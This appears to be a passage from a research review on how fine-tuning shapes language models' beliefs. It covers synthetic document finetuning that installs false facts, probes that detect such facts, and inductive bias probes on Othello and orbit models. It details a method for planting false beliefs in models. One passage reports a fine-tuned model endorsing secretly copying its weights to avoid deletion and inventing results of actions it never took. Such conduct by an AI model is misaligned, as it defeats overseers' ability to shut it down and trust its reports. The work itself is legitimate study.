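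When asked directly, the respondents never claimed to know the real item. But on average they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the twins, and household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower. A preference for familiar-sounding names wouldn't explain both differences, so at least some of what the model knew about the chemicals probably affected the ratings. The names themselves may also have contained clues about the items. People who had never heard of either item might prefer the real name too, but Lee and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison.

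*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested knowledge that was in the prompt instead of the weights. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion then asks what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang measured how often replies included the correct details and subtracted how often they included the other version's details. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech the character could not hear.

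Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived, but for foreign speech they leaked just as much in the scenes where they did so. Asking them to write the line as the scene's author instead of as the character lowered the leak by only 6 points. These results are a problem for the comparison with an author, because a competent author would keep the character ignorant. Defenders of the persona selection model can answer that the language model is simulating the character badly. Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked, which gives that answer some support. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew, and at 3 points when it reasoned more before replying.

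A model that succeeded with one prompt could fail with another. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's description. A fine-tuned character that seems to lack the right knowledge in the format of its training data might be just as sensitive to format, though both studies created all their characters with prompts.

The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe, which reduced the leak to zero. This worked because the hidden fact was in the input, where a program could remove it. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin has its knowledge of DNA in its weights, so the nearest equivalent would be to use a model that had never read about DNA.

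## Can fine-tuning install a world that the model did not already contain?

A fine-tuned model may answer like a Victorian because training brought out a worldview it already contained, or because training installed a new one. Testing the first explanation requires a comparison with worlds that nobody has ever written about. If fine-tuning can instil an invented fact as deeply as a historical belief, then passing tests of belief after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model contained the belief before.

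Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the original model already contained the world in question, and $E$ the result that the fine-tuned model passes the tests. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}$$

Suppose that $S$ has a prior probability of 0.5 and that fine-tuning succeeds with nine out of ten stored worlds. If it succeeds with only three out of ten invented worlds, a success raises the probability of $S$ to 0.75. If it succeeds with nine out of ten invented worlds, a success leaves the probability at 0.5.

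### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

One common way to install an invented fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method used to teach Qwen3-32B about its supposed mistakes. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the version that later studies adapted. Its false facts already included the claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

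The procedure starts with a detailed description of a world in which this is true and bakers also put frozen butter in the batter. The next step is to summarise the description as a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, turns each kind into more specific ideas, and writes several documents per idea. It then criticises and rewrites every document.

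At first, the rewriting seemed to increase belief substantially. Wang and colleagues later found a bug that had kept the description from the model writing the drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

Finally, a chat model trains on the documents by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in ordinary web pages. For each fact, they spent roughly $80 on 40,000 documents, which averaged about 500 tokens each.

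They also tested which features of the documents matter. Starting from poor documents, some with placeholders such as "[Name Here]", they found that consistency with the description and direct statements of the fact helped a great deal, while realism mattered much less. Citing famous institutions, fictional ones or none made no clear difference. This fits poorly with a strictly Bayesian account of fine-tuning, in which a claim from a trusted source should count for more.

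### Plausibility and model size

Wang and colleagues trained several chat models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, on three kinds of false facts: events after the model's knowledge cutoff, events before it, and egregious falsehoods, including the cakes. The models accepted most of these facts. They chose the false option in multiple-choice questions and answered open questions as if the facts were true. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to reason about which was more likely real. Scores on this test fell steadily as the facts became less plausible.

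The tests can give different results for the same egregious falsehood. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not with the square as it really does, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when it saw descriptions of both laws side by side, it recognised that the cubic law was false. The model could use the law as a premise without accepting it on reflection, much as the Darwin models used the aether.

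In tests so far, more capable models have been no better at resisting false documents. Wang and colleagues trained three Claude models of increasing capability on the egregious falsehoods and found roughly the same degree of belief in each. In OpenAI's GPT models, and in a family of models that differed only in size, scores on the tests that set the true and false versions against each other stayed level or rose with capability or size. All of these models are several generations old, so the trend may not continue.

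Synthetic documents also taught models true events from after their training cutoff about as well as real documents did, and sometimes better. SDF therefore seems to install false events in much the same way that models learn true ones.

### Comparison with prompts and direct edits

Slocum and colleagues extended this work to 24 false facts and added a grade for subtle technical errors. They installed each fact in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

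| Grade | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights so that it completes a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" with 450°F instead of 350°F. Because AlphaEdit edits one sentence at a time, they first split each description into single claims.

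The direct edits did badly throughout. They often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact but not a coherent whole, and the edited models rarely used the fact in related tasks. Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the facts, including in tasks very unlike the training documents, such as writing software. Belief in the cubic law changed an SDF model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

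Unlike the prompted models, the SDF models mostly kept asserting the false fact when challenged, except for some egregious falsehoods. In debates, they often tried to convince the opponent, citing details from the description. Warning them that their training had included something false lowered their belief only slightly.

Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the error either. Slocum and colleagues installed six false facts in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to make it reason longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Reasoning had made the same model slower to adopt mistakes that documents attributed to Qwen3, but those documents also stated that the claims were false.

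The high scores for events after the cutoff partly reflect what the model would have guessed anyway. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false version the event never happened. The original model already tended to find the false version more plausible. It also refused to answer open questions about these events half the time, compared with a fifth after training, and the scores exclude refusals.

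### Separating false facts from true ones by probe

As with prompting, most facts installed by SDF passed a standard truth probe, which also classified the real facts they replaced as false. The egregious falsehoods were the main exception. The adversarial probes were much harder to pass. For this test, Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to install 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not installed, trained a probe on 59 of the 60, and applied it to the one left out. Including installed true facts prevents the probe from succeeding merely by recognising material from synthetic documents.

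The probes missed all of the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. They identified the remaining SDF facts as false. When the researchers left the installed true facts out of the probes' training, the probes detected more of the events from before the cutoff, presumably because they could use traces of the documents themselves.

An analysis of one such probe found that features which respond to hypothetical scenarios counted towards "false", so the network may represent some installed facts a little like suppositions. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which can be used to identify the subject. A fact that the model fully accepts might also leave such a trace.

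### Why basic facts resist change

The cubic law stayed fragile even with 40,000 documents behind it. Models that used it in physics problems could still identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text. A likely reason is that the true law has support from many other facts. If gravity weakens as $1/r^n$, a planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ has a year of length

$$T \propto r^{(n+1)/2}$$

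Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last $5.2^{1.5} \approx 12$ Earth years under the real inverse-square law and $5.2^2 \approx 27$ under an inverse-cube law. Orbits would also be unstable under an inverse-cube law, since a small disturbance could send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. The model's training data includes many texts about Jupiter's year, the Moon and the tides, all of which fit the inverse-square law. New documents about gravity contradict these facts but do not replace them.

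The writer of the description can try to repair the damage. Slocum and colleagues mention the question of whether the cubic law changes the length of the Earth's year or some other mechanism preserves it, but either answer raises further questions. Changing the baking temperature of cakes has fewer consequences, and Indonesia's application to BRICS has hardly any that the model could check.

The prior probability of a fact predicted success fairly well. Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to choose between the true and the false version of each fact and recorded the log-probability of the false one. This log-probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's rating of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

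These results fit the idea that facts support one another, but repetition may be a simpler explanation. The inverse square law appears in a vast number of documents, which might make it hard to overwrite even if nothing else depended on it. One could test this by comparing facts that appear equally often but differ in how much follows from them. For example, the opening line of a famous poem is repeated as often as many laws of physics, but almost nothing follows from it. If SDF could change the line easily but not an equally common law, that would be good evidence that facts support one another.

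### What the documents have to supply

Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and more documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious falsehoods. Variety also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, the model trained only on paraphrases of the description. It did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly.

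With the old bird names, fine-tuning on 208 short replies was enough to make the model bring up the telegraph. The model could not have inferred the telegraph from an old name for a warbler. The two are connected only because the same people wrote about both, so the model must have learned the connection in pretraining. By contrast, a model that accepts the cubic law can work out by reasoning how the law affects planets around other stars.

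Nobody who wrote the pretraining text believed in the invented world, so the model could not have learned what other opinions go with its beliefs. Those beliefs can spread by inference, but they can spread by association only where the synthetic documents supply the associations. A model's firmness about a single claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim belonged to a stored worldview. It is much better evidence if training on a small dataset also changes the model's beliefs about logically unrelated subjects. The comparison is rough, since nobody has reported how firmly the bird-name model would defend its nineteenth-century beliefs in a debate.

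### How far a false fact spreads in small models

An independent replication on small Llama 3 models measured the spread directly. The researcher trained models with three and eight billion parameters (3B and 8B) on three of the egregious falsehoods from the first SDF study. For each one, the researcher wrote 20 statements that the falsehood makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated controls. If astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, for instance, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. A truth probe assigned each statement a probability before and after training. The table shows the average changes:

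| False fact | 3B: the fact itself | 3B: related statements | 8B: the fact itself | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the 8B model, the score for the cake fact rose considerably, but the scores for statements that should have followed from it did not change. Only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to the statements it implies, and it also lowered the scores for the negated statements by 0.26. The 3B model showed more spread, but its scores for the unrelated controls also changed, so part of the apparent spread may be general disturbance.

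The dwarf planet example shows a weakness of the method. Before any training, the probe gave this invented discovery a probability of 0.94 in the 3B model and 0.85 in the 8B model. The models can hardly have believed in a planet made up for the experiment, so the probe was probably responding to plausibility. The high starting scores also left little room for an increase.

Training on falsehoods also made plain truths and plain falsehoods harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between their average probabilities was 0.88 before training and fell by about 0.15 on average, even with a newly fitted probe. The false content may have caused the drop, since training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap intact. A change of subject could also have caused it, since training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap by 0.13.

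Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related side effect without using a probe. They asked models to classify 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari, as real or fictional. Models trained by SDF on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart. Some apparent belief in an installed fact may therefore be a greater readiness to accept anything. As with Darwin and the aether, testing matched falsehoods that training should not affect would help show how much of the apparent belief this explains.

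### A model that accepts any stated fact

SDF normally requires a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with one. They generated documents for thousands of false facts and began each training example with a system prompt that stated the relevant fact inside a tag. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document that followed. They then put new false facts in the tag and used the model for ordinary chat.

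The original model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt as its source 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. After this training, when questions required working out consequences or making rough estimates, the model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained by SDF on that specific fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged. It also did worse than SDF-trained models on facts dated after the cutoff, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

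The original model often accepted the fact but cited the prompt, so part of the improvement is that the trained model cites the prompt less often. Training also made the model act on new facts more often, with or without a citation. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, that rate rose from 30% to as much as 57%.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. This is encouraging, though the translation was fitted to the original model and may miss doubts that the trained model encodes differently.

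The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so they may share features that make them easy to accept. Even so, the model can't have already contained a separate world for each of these thousands of facts. It more likely learned a general procedure for treating a stated premise as its own knowledge. If so, a model could also answer consistently from an 1882 worldview by reasoning from premises, without selecting a Victorian persona it already contained.

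### Does a newly learned fact change behaviour?

In 2026, another independent researcher tested whether a language model acts differently after coming to believe something important. The researcher taught the chat model Qwen3-32B that a research consortium would conclude in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. The training used 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, repeated three times, with no ordinary web pages. The model then scored highly on most of the tests of belief that Slocum and colleagues had developed. Putting a description of this scenario in the prompt also worked well.

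The researcher then asked 50 questions about an imaginary AI that had stolen from its user and claimed the money as wages. The original model almost never took the AI's side. The fine-tuned model did so in 38% of its answers, and the original model did so much more often when its prompt included the description.

Another language model also tested the fine-tuned model in longer conversations, using seven scenarios, five times each. The fine-tuned model's behaviour changed greatly in one, an interview about the welfare of AI systems. It called itself a moral person, although the report covered only certain models from 2027, and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. It also repeatedly changed its answer about whether it had made up the consortium. In five workplace scenarios, most of which involved conflicts between humans and AIs, it behaved much like the original model.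 In the remaining scenario, it invented the results of actions it had not taken, which made the comparison useless.

The researcher suggests that the model needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to recall the fact. This would explain why the prompt was more effective, since it includes the fact in every conversation. The unchanged behaviour is hard to interpret, because someone who accepts that certain AI systems of 2027 are moral persons can still consistently obey an order to shut down a data pipeline. A fact with clearer practical consequences would make a better test. Also, five conversations per scenario can reveal only large differences.

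### Political conversations and factual documents

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the two kinds of training more directly. Models trained on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views in one experiment, and on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses in the other.

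The political conversations changed answers to direct political questions most. The effect faded as questions became more distant in meaning, but the conversations still affected a practical task that measured gender bias. The documents changed the models' attitudes only on questions directly about the subject, not on loosely related questions or practical tasks. The paper concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts in documents.

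One would expect this pattern if conversations select an existing political outlook, while documents add isolated claims. Liberal and conservative authors are abundant in the pretraining text, and their opinions on different subjects are correlated. But the experiments differed in subject as well as format. The conversations also included examples of how to answer, which the documents did not. A fairer comparison would present both the political views and the claims about factory farming in each format.

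The format of the training data seems to matter less for plain facts. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant recommends baking cakes at 450°F. Training on both sides of these conversations installed the fact as well as training on documents did. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's replies worked less well.

Work on political fine-tuning gives some support to the idea of a shared outlook. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models contained some neurons that affected their stance on many political topics and others that affected only one. Suppressing 5% of neurons during fine-tuning largely prevented a change on one topic from spreading to others. However, such spread doesn't guarantee a coherent outlook. Terry's models changed their politics after training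 on sports teams, but not in the direction the teams' regions would suggest.

Documents that describe the model itself can also change its behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The texts discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it, and the models exploited such flaws more or less often depending on the texts' content. A claim about factory farming gives a model no comparable information about how it is expected to act.

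Training on documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended principles, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of good behaviour. Models trained on documents about different principles could learn different values from the same demonstrations. This resembles the proposed test with a modern birdwatching club, in which new documents would change what old bird names imply.

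The same design could test whether fine-tuning can bring out a whole invented world as it does a historical one. Researchers could train a base model on documents from an imaginary century, with its own medicine, politics and names for birds, and then fine-tune it on 208 of those names. If the model then gave that century's answers about medicine, we would know that a few narrow examples can bring out a world that synthetic text had installed.

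## What does extrapolation after fine-tuning show about what a model has learned?

Researchers who fine-tune a chat model on old bird names have no complete list of what its world model should now contain. Orbits and board games are easier to study because we know exactly what structure produced the data. In these settings, a world model is a hidden state structure, such as the board behind a list of Othello moves or the masses, positions and velocities behind a planet's path.

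Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used such settings to develop the inductive bias probe. The method fine-tunes a model many times on small datasets that fit a proposed world model, then checks whether the fine-tuned models' predictions for new inputs also fit it. Unlike a truth probe, it does not use the model's activations.

### Two measures of extrapolation

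The proposed world model assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$. In Othello, $x$ is a sequence of moves and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. To build each of 100 datasets, Vafa and colleagues labelled every board 0 or 1 at random and gave 100 move sequences the labels of their boards. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other sequences. Because the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a board the model hasn't seen. But if two sequences lead to the same board, the model should give them the same label.

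By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better than another when averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A method that extrapolates well must therefore favour some functions over others. A model that has learned a world should favour functions that depend only on that world's state.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first measure, the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB), is the probability that two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction:

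$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

The second, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB), is the probability that two inputs in different states receive different predictions:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Both probabilities are averages over random pairs of inputs and random datasets. Suppose that sequences $a$ and $b$ lead to board S, that $c$ and $d$ lead to board T, and that three fine-tuning runs produce these predictions:

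| Run | Label of S | Label of T | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run has two pairs from the same board, $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$. Across the three runs, these pairs agree in four of six cases, so R-IB is 4/6, or 0.67. Each run also has four pairs from different boards. These pairs differ twice in run 1, never in run 2 and twice in run 3, so D-IB is 4/12, or 0.33.

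Even a model that follows the boards exactly would average a D-IB of only 0.5 over many runs, because independently drawn labels for two different boards agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. They give no formula, and a sentence in their appendix reverses the two ends of the scale, but the obvious choice is to double D-IB and replace R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1. The example then scores 0.33 for respecting state and 0.67 for distinguishing it.

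Neither score means much without the other. A model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, because it never distinguishes between states. A model that guesses at random for every input has a perfect D-IB of 1 but an R-IB of 0.

Outputs for orbits are continuous, so the researchers measure the squared difference between two predictions instead of checking whether they are equal. They compare it with the difference for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as input. If the tested model extrapolates from the state, it should make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle does.

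### Accurate orbits and the wrong force law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. The model saw only positions and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were very accurate on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

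The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. The predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions implied, the researchers trained the model on force magnitudes from thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One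 was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search returned Newton's law every time for an oracle that predicted forces from the two most similar known states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because each sample was a random draw from one test set and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The five formulas show that no short formula fits those predictions well. This could happen if the predictions came from a single complicated function, or from one that is mostly noise.

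The comparison with the oracle was also a little unfair, because the oracle received the planet's mass directly. The transformer could hardly have worked out a light planet's mass from positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal the ratio of the masses, but the search still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$. In the test on our own solar system, they had scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. Missing information about mass therefore doesn't explain the failure.

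### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The lattice experiment has a much simpler world, in which an agent moves along a line of up to five positions. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the agent can't step off either end. The Othello models learned from 20 million games. In both experiments, Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with networks that carry a running summary of the sequence, including the older RNN and LSTM and the more recent Mamba. After training on next-token prediction, every network's top prediction was legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

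The table gives the rescaled scores of untrained networks, followed by those of networks trained to predict the next token:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
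| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |

In the line task, pretraining made every network's predictions reflect the state better, but the transformer did worst. All the networks scored high when the line had two positions, and their scores fell as it became longer. Training the transformer to predict Othello moves improved neither of its scores.

The researchers suspected that the models grouped boards by their legal next moves, because predicting moves requires nothing more. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They then split D-IB into two parts, and the transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five networks showed this gap in Othello and on the line, where the three middle positions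 allow the same moves.

General similarity might explain some of this. On a line of five positions, pairs of middle positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, while other pairs are 2.3 steps apart. A network that gave neighbouring positions similar labels would therefore produce a gap even if it ignored which moves were legal. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble one another more than other boards do. Comparing only pairs that differ in the same number of squares would help separate the two explanations. But similarity can't explain why models gave different labels to sequences that led to the same board.

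### Do higher scores predict better transfer?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three useful functions of the board, such as whether it has more black or white pieces. They report that networks with better probe scores learned these functions better. Their evidence is the correlation between accuracy on each task and R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which they give without signs as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

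Recalculating them from the published tables gives almost the same values, but all three are negative. In other words, networks with a higher ratio learned the new tasks less well. The main reason is the untrained RNN, which had the worst accuracy on two of the three tasks and close to the worst on the other. Its predictions were so erratic that it had a nearly perfect D-IB, and therefore a ratio of about 23, when no other network exceeded 5. (A caption gives the ratio as R-IB / D-IB, but that version doesn't reproduce the published figures.)

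R-IB by itself correlates positively with accuracy, at between about 0.5 and 0.8 for the three tasks. This gives some support to the researchers' conclusion, though the ratio they chose does not. The transformer is an exception. Pretraining raised its accuracy at deciding which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%, although its probe scores suggested that it had gained nothing. It must have learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

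### Language models given the task in a prompt

Full inductive bias probes of commercial language models would be expensive, and their developers don't release the weights for fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues instead ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. They told each model that a planet was orbiting the Sun and listed its position at 450 times, along with the size of the force at ten of them. They called the force values "outcomes", without mentioning force, and asked the model to predict the other 440.

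A physicist who recognised the numbers would need only one of them. The masses don't change within a solar system, so the force varies as $1/r^2$. In the prompt that the paper prints, the planet starts about 27.0 astronomical units from the Sun, where the force is about $2.91 \times 10^{-5}$. At the last time the distance is about 25.6 units, so the force should be

$$2.91 \times 10^{-5} \times \left(\frac{27.0}{25.6}\right)^2 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

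The models' predictions were mostly poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. All three models could have stated the law if asked, so they either failed to recognise that it applied or made mistakes in the 450 calculations. Testing them with a prompt that identified the outcomes as forces would distinguish between these explanations.

### A map with invented cities

A model may extrapolate badly after fine-tuning because its world model is poor, or because fine-tuning failed to use a good one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied a case where the world model was good. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. A small transformer never saw the coordinates and learned only from the results of seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities, finding the angle formed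 by three, or determining whether one city lies inside a ring of others.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities internally in very different ways. Training on distance produced something like threads, and training on angles produced a surface. Park compared these arrangements using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score was as low as 0.48 for some pairs of single-task models, but always above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks each, even when they had no task in common. Models could not learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they learned it easily alongside any other task. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map.

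Park then invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the Atlantic, and fine-tuned the seven-task model to add it. Each fine-tuning set had 100,000 examples of one task involving Atlantis, plus some of the original data to prevent forgetting. Adding Atlantis changed none of the old answers, so a model with a single map could have just added the new cities to it.

After learning about Atlantis through angles, the model could use the new cities in all seven tasks, but after learning about it through distances, it could use them only for distances. The angle result shows that gradient descent can add a new city to the model's existing map. Training on distances failed to do this, even though the distance data contained just as much information about where the cities are.

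Park fine-tuned models on Atlantis data from all 21 pairs of tasks, and the pairs that included distance did worse than the better of their two tasks alone. The poor results reflect errors in where the model internally places Atlantis. Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the model's activations for ordinary cities, then applied it to the Atlantis cities. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances. When Atlantis was part of the pretraining data, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so its position in the middle of the ocean did not cause the errors. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty with distances.

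Park calls distance a "divergent" task because models trained on it alone had unusual internal arrangements. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent on distances stores new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use. This is still a hypothesis based on only one divergent task. The small replication with Llama models had a comparable result in language. The 8B model's belief in hotter cakes rose, but its belief in the consequences did not.

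### Is fine-tuning to blame?

A critic can therefore argue that the inductive bias probe measures the fine-tuning procedure as much as the model. Atlantis supports this objection, since the training data determined whether the same map incorporated new cities. Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by varying the procedure. For the Othello transformer, increasing the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500 changed R-IB from 0.78 to 0.71 and D-IB from 0.59 to 0.63, so more training would probably not have helped. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 had a larger effect, raising D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowering R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58.

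They also define what they are testing as a learning algorithm, which includes the fine-tuning. This makes sense for someone who wants to adapt a model to a new task, because knowledge that fine-tuning can't reach is of little use. But a low score could mean either that the network hasn't stored the knowledge or that fine-tuning didn't reach it. A high score is more informative, because fine-tuning on random labels wouldn't lead a model to group inputs by state unless something in the network already favoured that grouping.

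### Boards decoded from Othello models

Earlier studies of OthelloGPT seem to contradict these results, because researchers could read the board state from the model's activations and change its predicted moves by editing that state. One possible reply is that a powerful enough probe might work out the board state on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the first of those studies, which used nonlinear probes.

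*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how accurate a probe could be using only simple summaries of the moves, such as whether and when someone last played on a square. These summaries ignore which pieces have since flipped. A linear probe that labels pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent is right about 98.6% of the time, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the richest of these summaries. The network must therefore have computed most of the effects of flipping. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies suggest that the network first updates its board and then chooses legal moves from it.

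Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sets of results in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. To explain why a network would represent squares that have no effect on the legal next moves, they separated three sources of training signal. The first is direct and comes from predicting the next move. The second arises because later predictions can use what the network computed earlier, and the third because the same weights process every position in the game. A square that is irrelevant now may matter ten moves later, so the weights learn to track it throughout.

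For squares that affect the next move, all the evidence pointed to a strong direct signal. For the other squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two signals were positive. The network so represented these squares less well, though still much better than chance, and the gap between the two groups grew in deeper layers. If fine-tuning relies mainly on the deepest layers, a model could represent nearly the whole board in its activations and still extrapolate mostly from the legal moves. Attaching the new output to a middle layer before running the inductive bias probe would test this.

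So even if researchers can decode the board from a model, fine-tuning won't necessarily use it. The same may be true of a chat model's knowledge of Victorian medicine.

### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit results to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, so it has to learn how far apart they are. Unless it learns this accurately, it can't compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had learned the distances only roughly. The best linear direction accounted for 86% of the variance in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud.

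They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding a little noise during training so that errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
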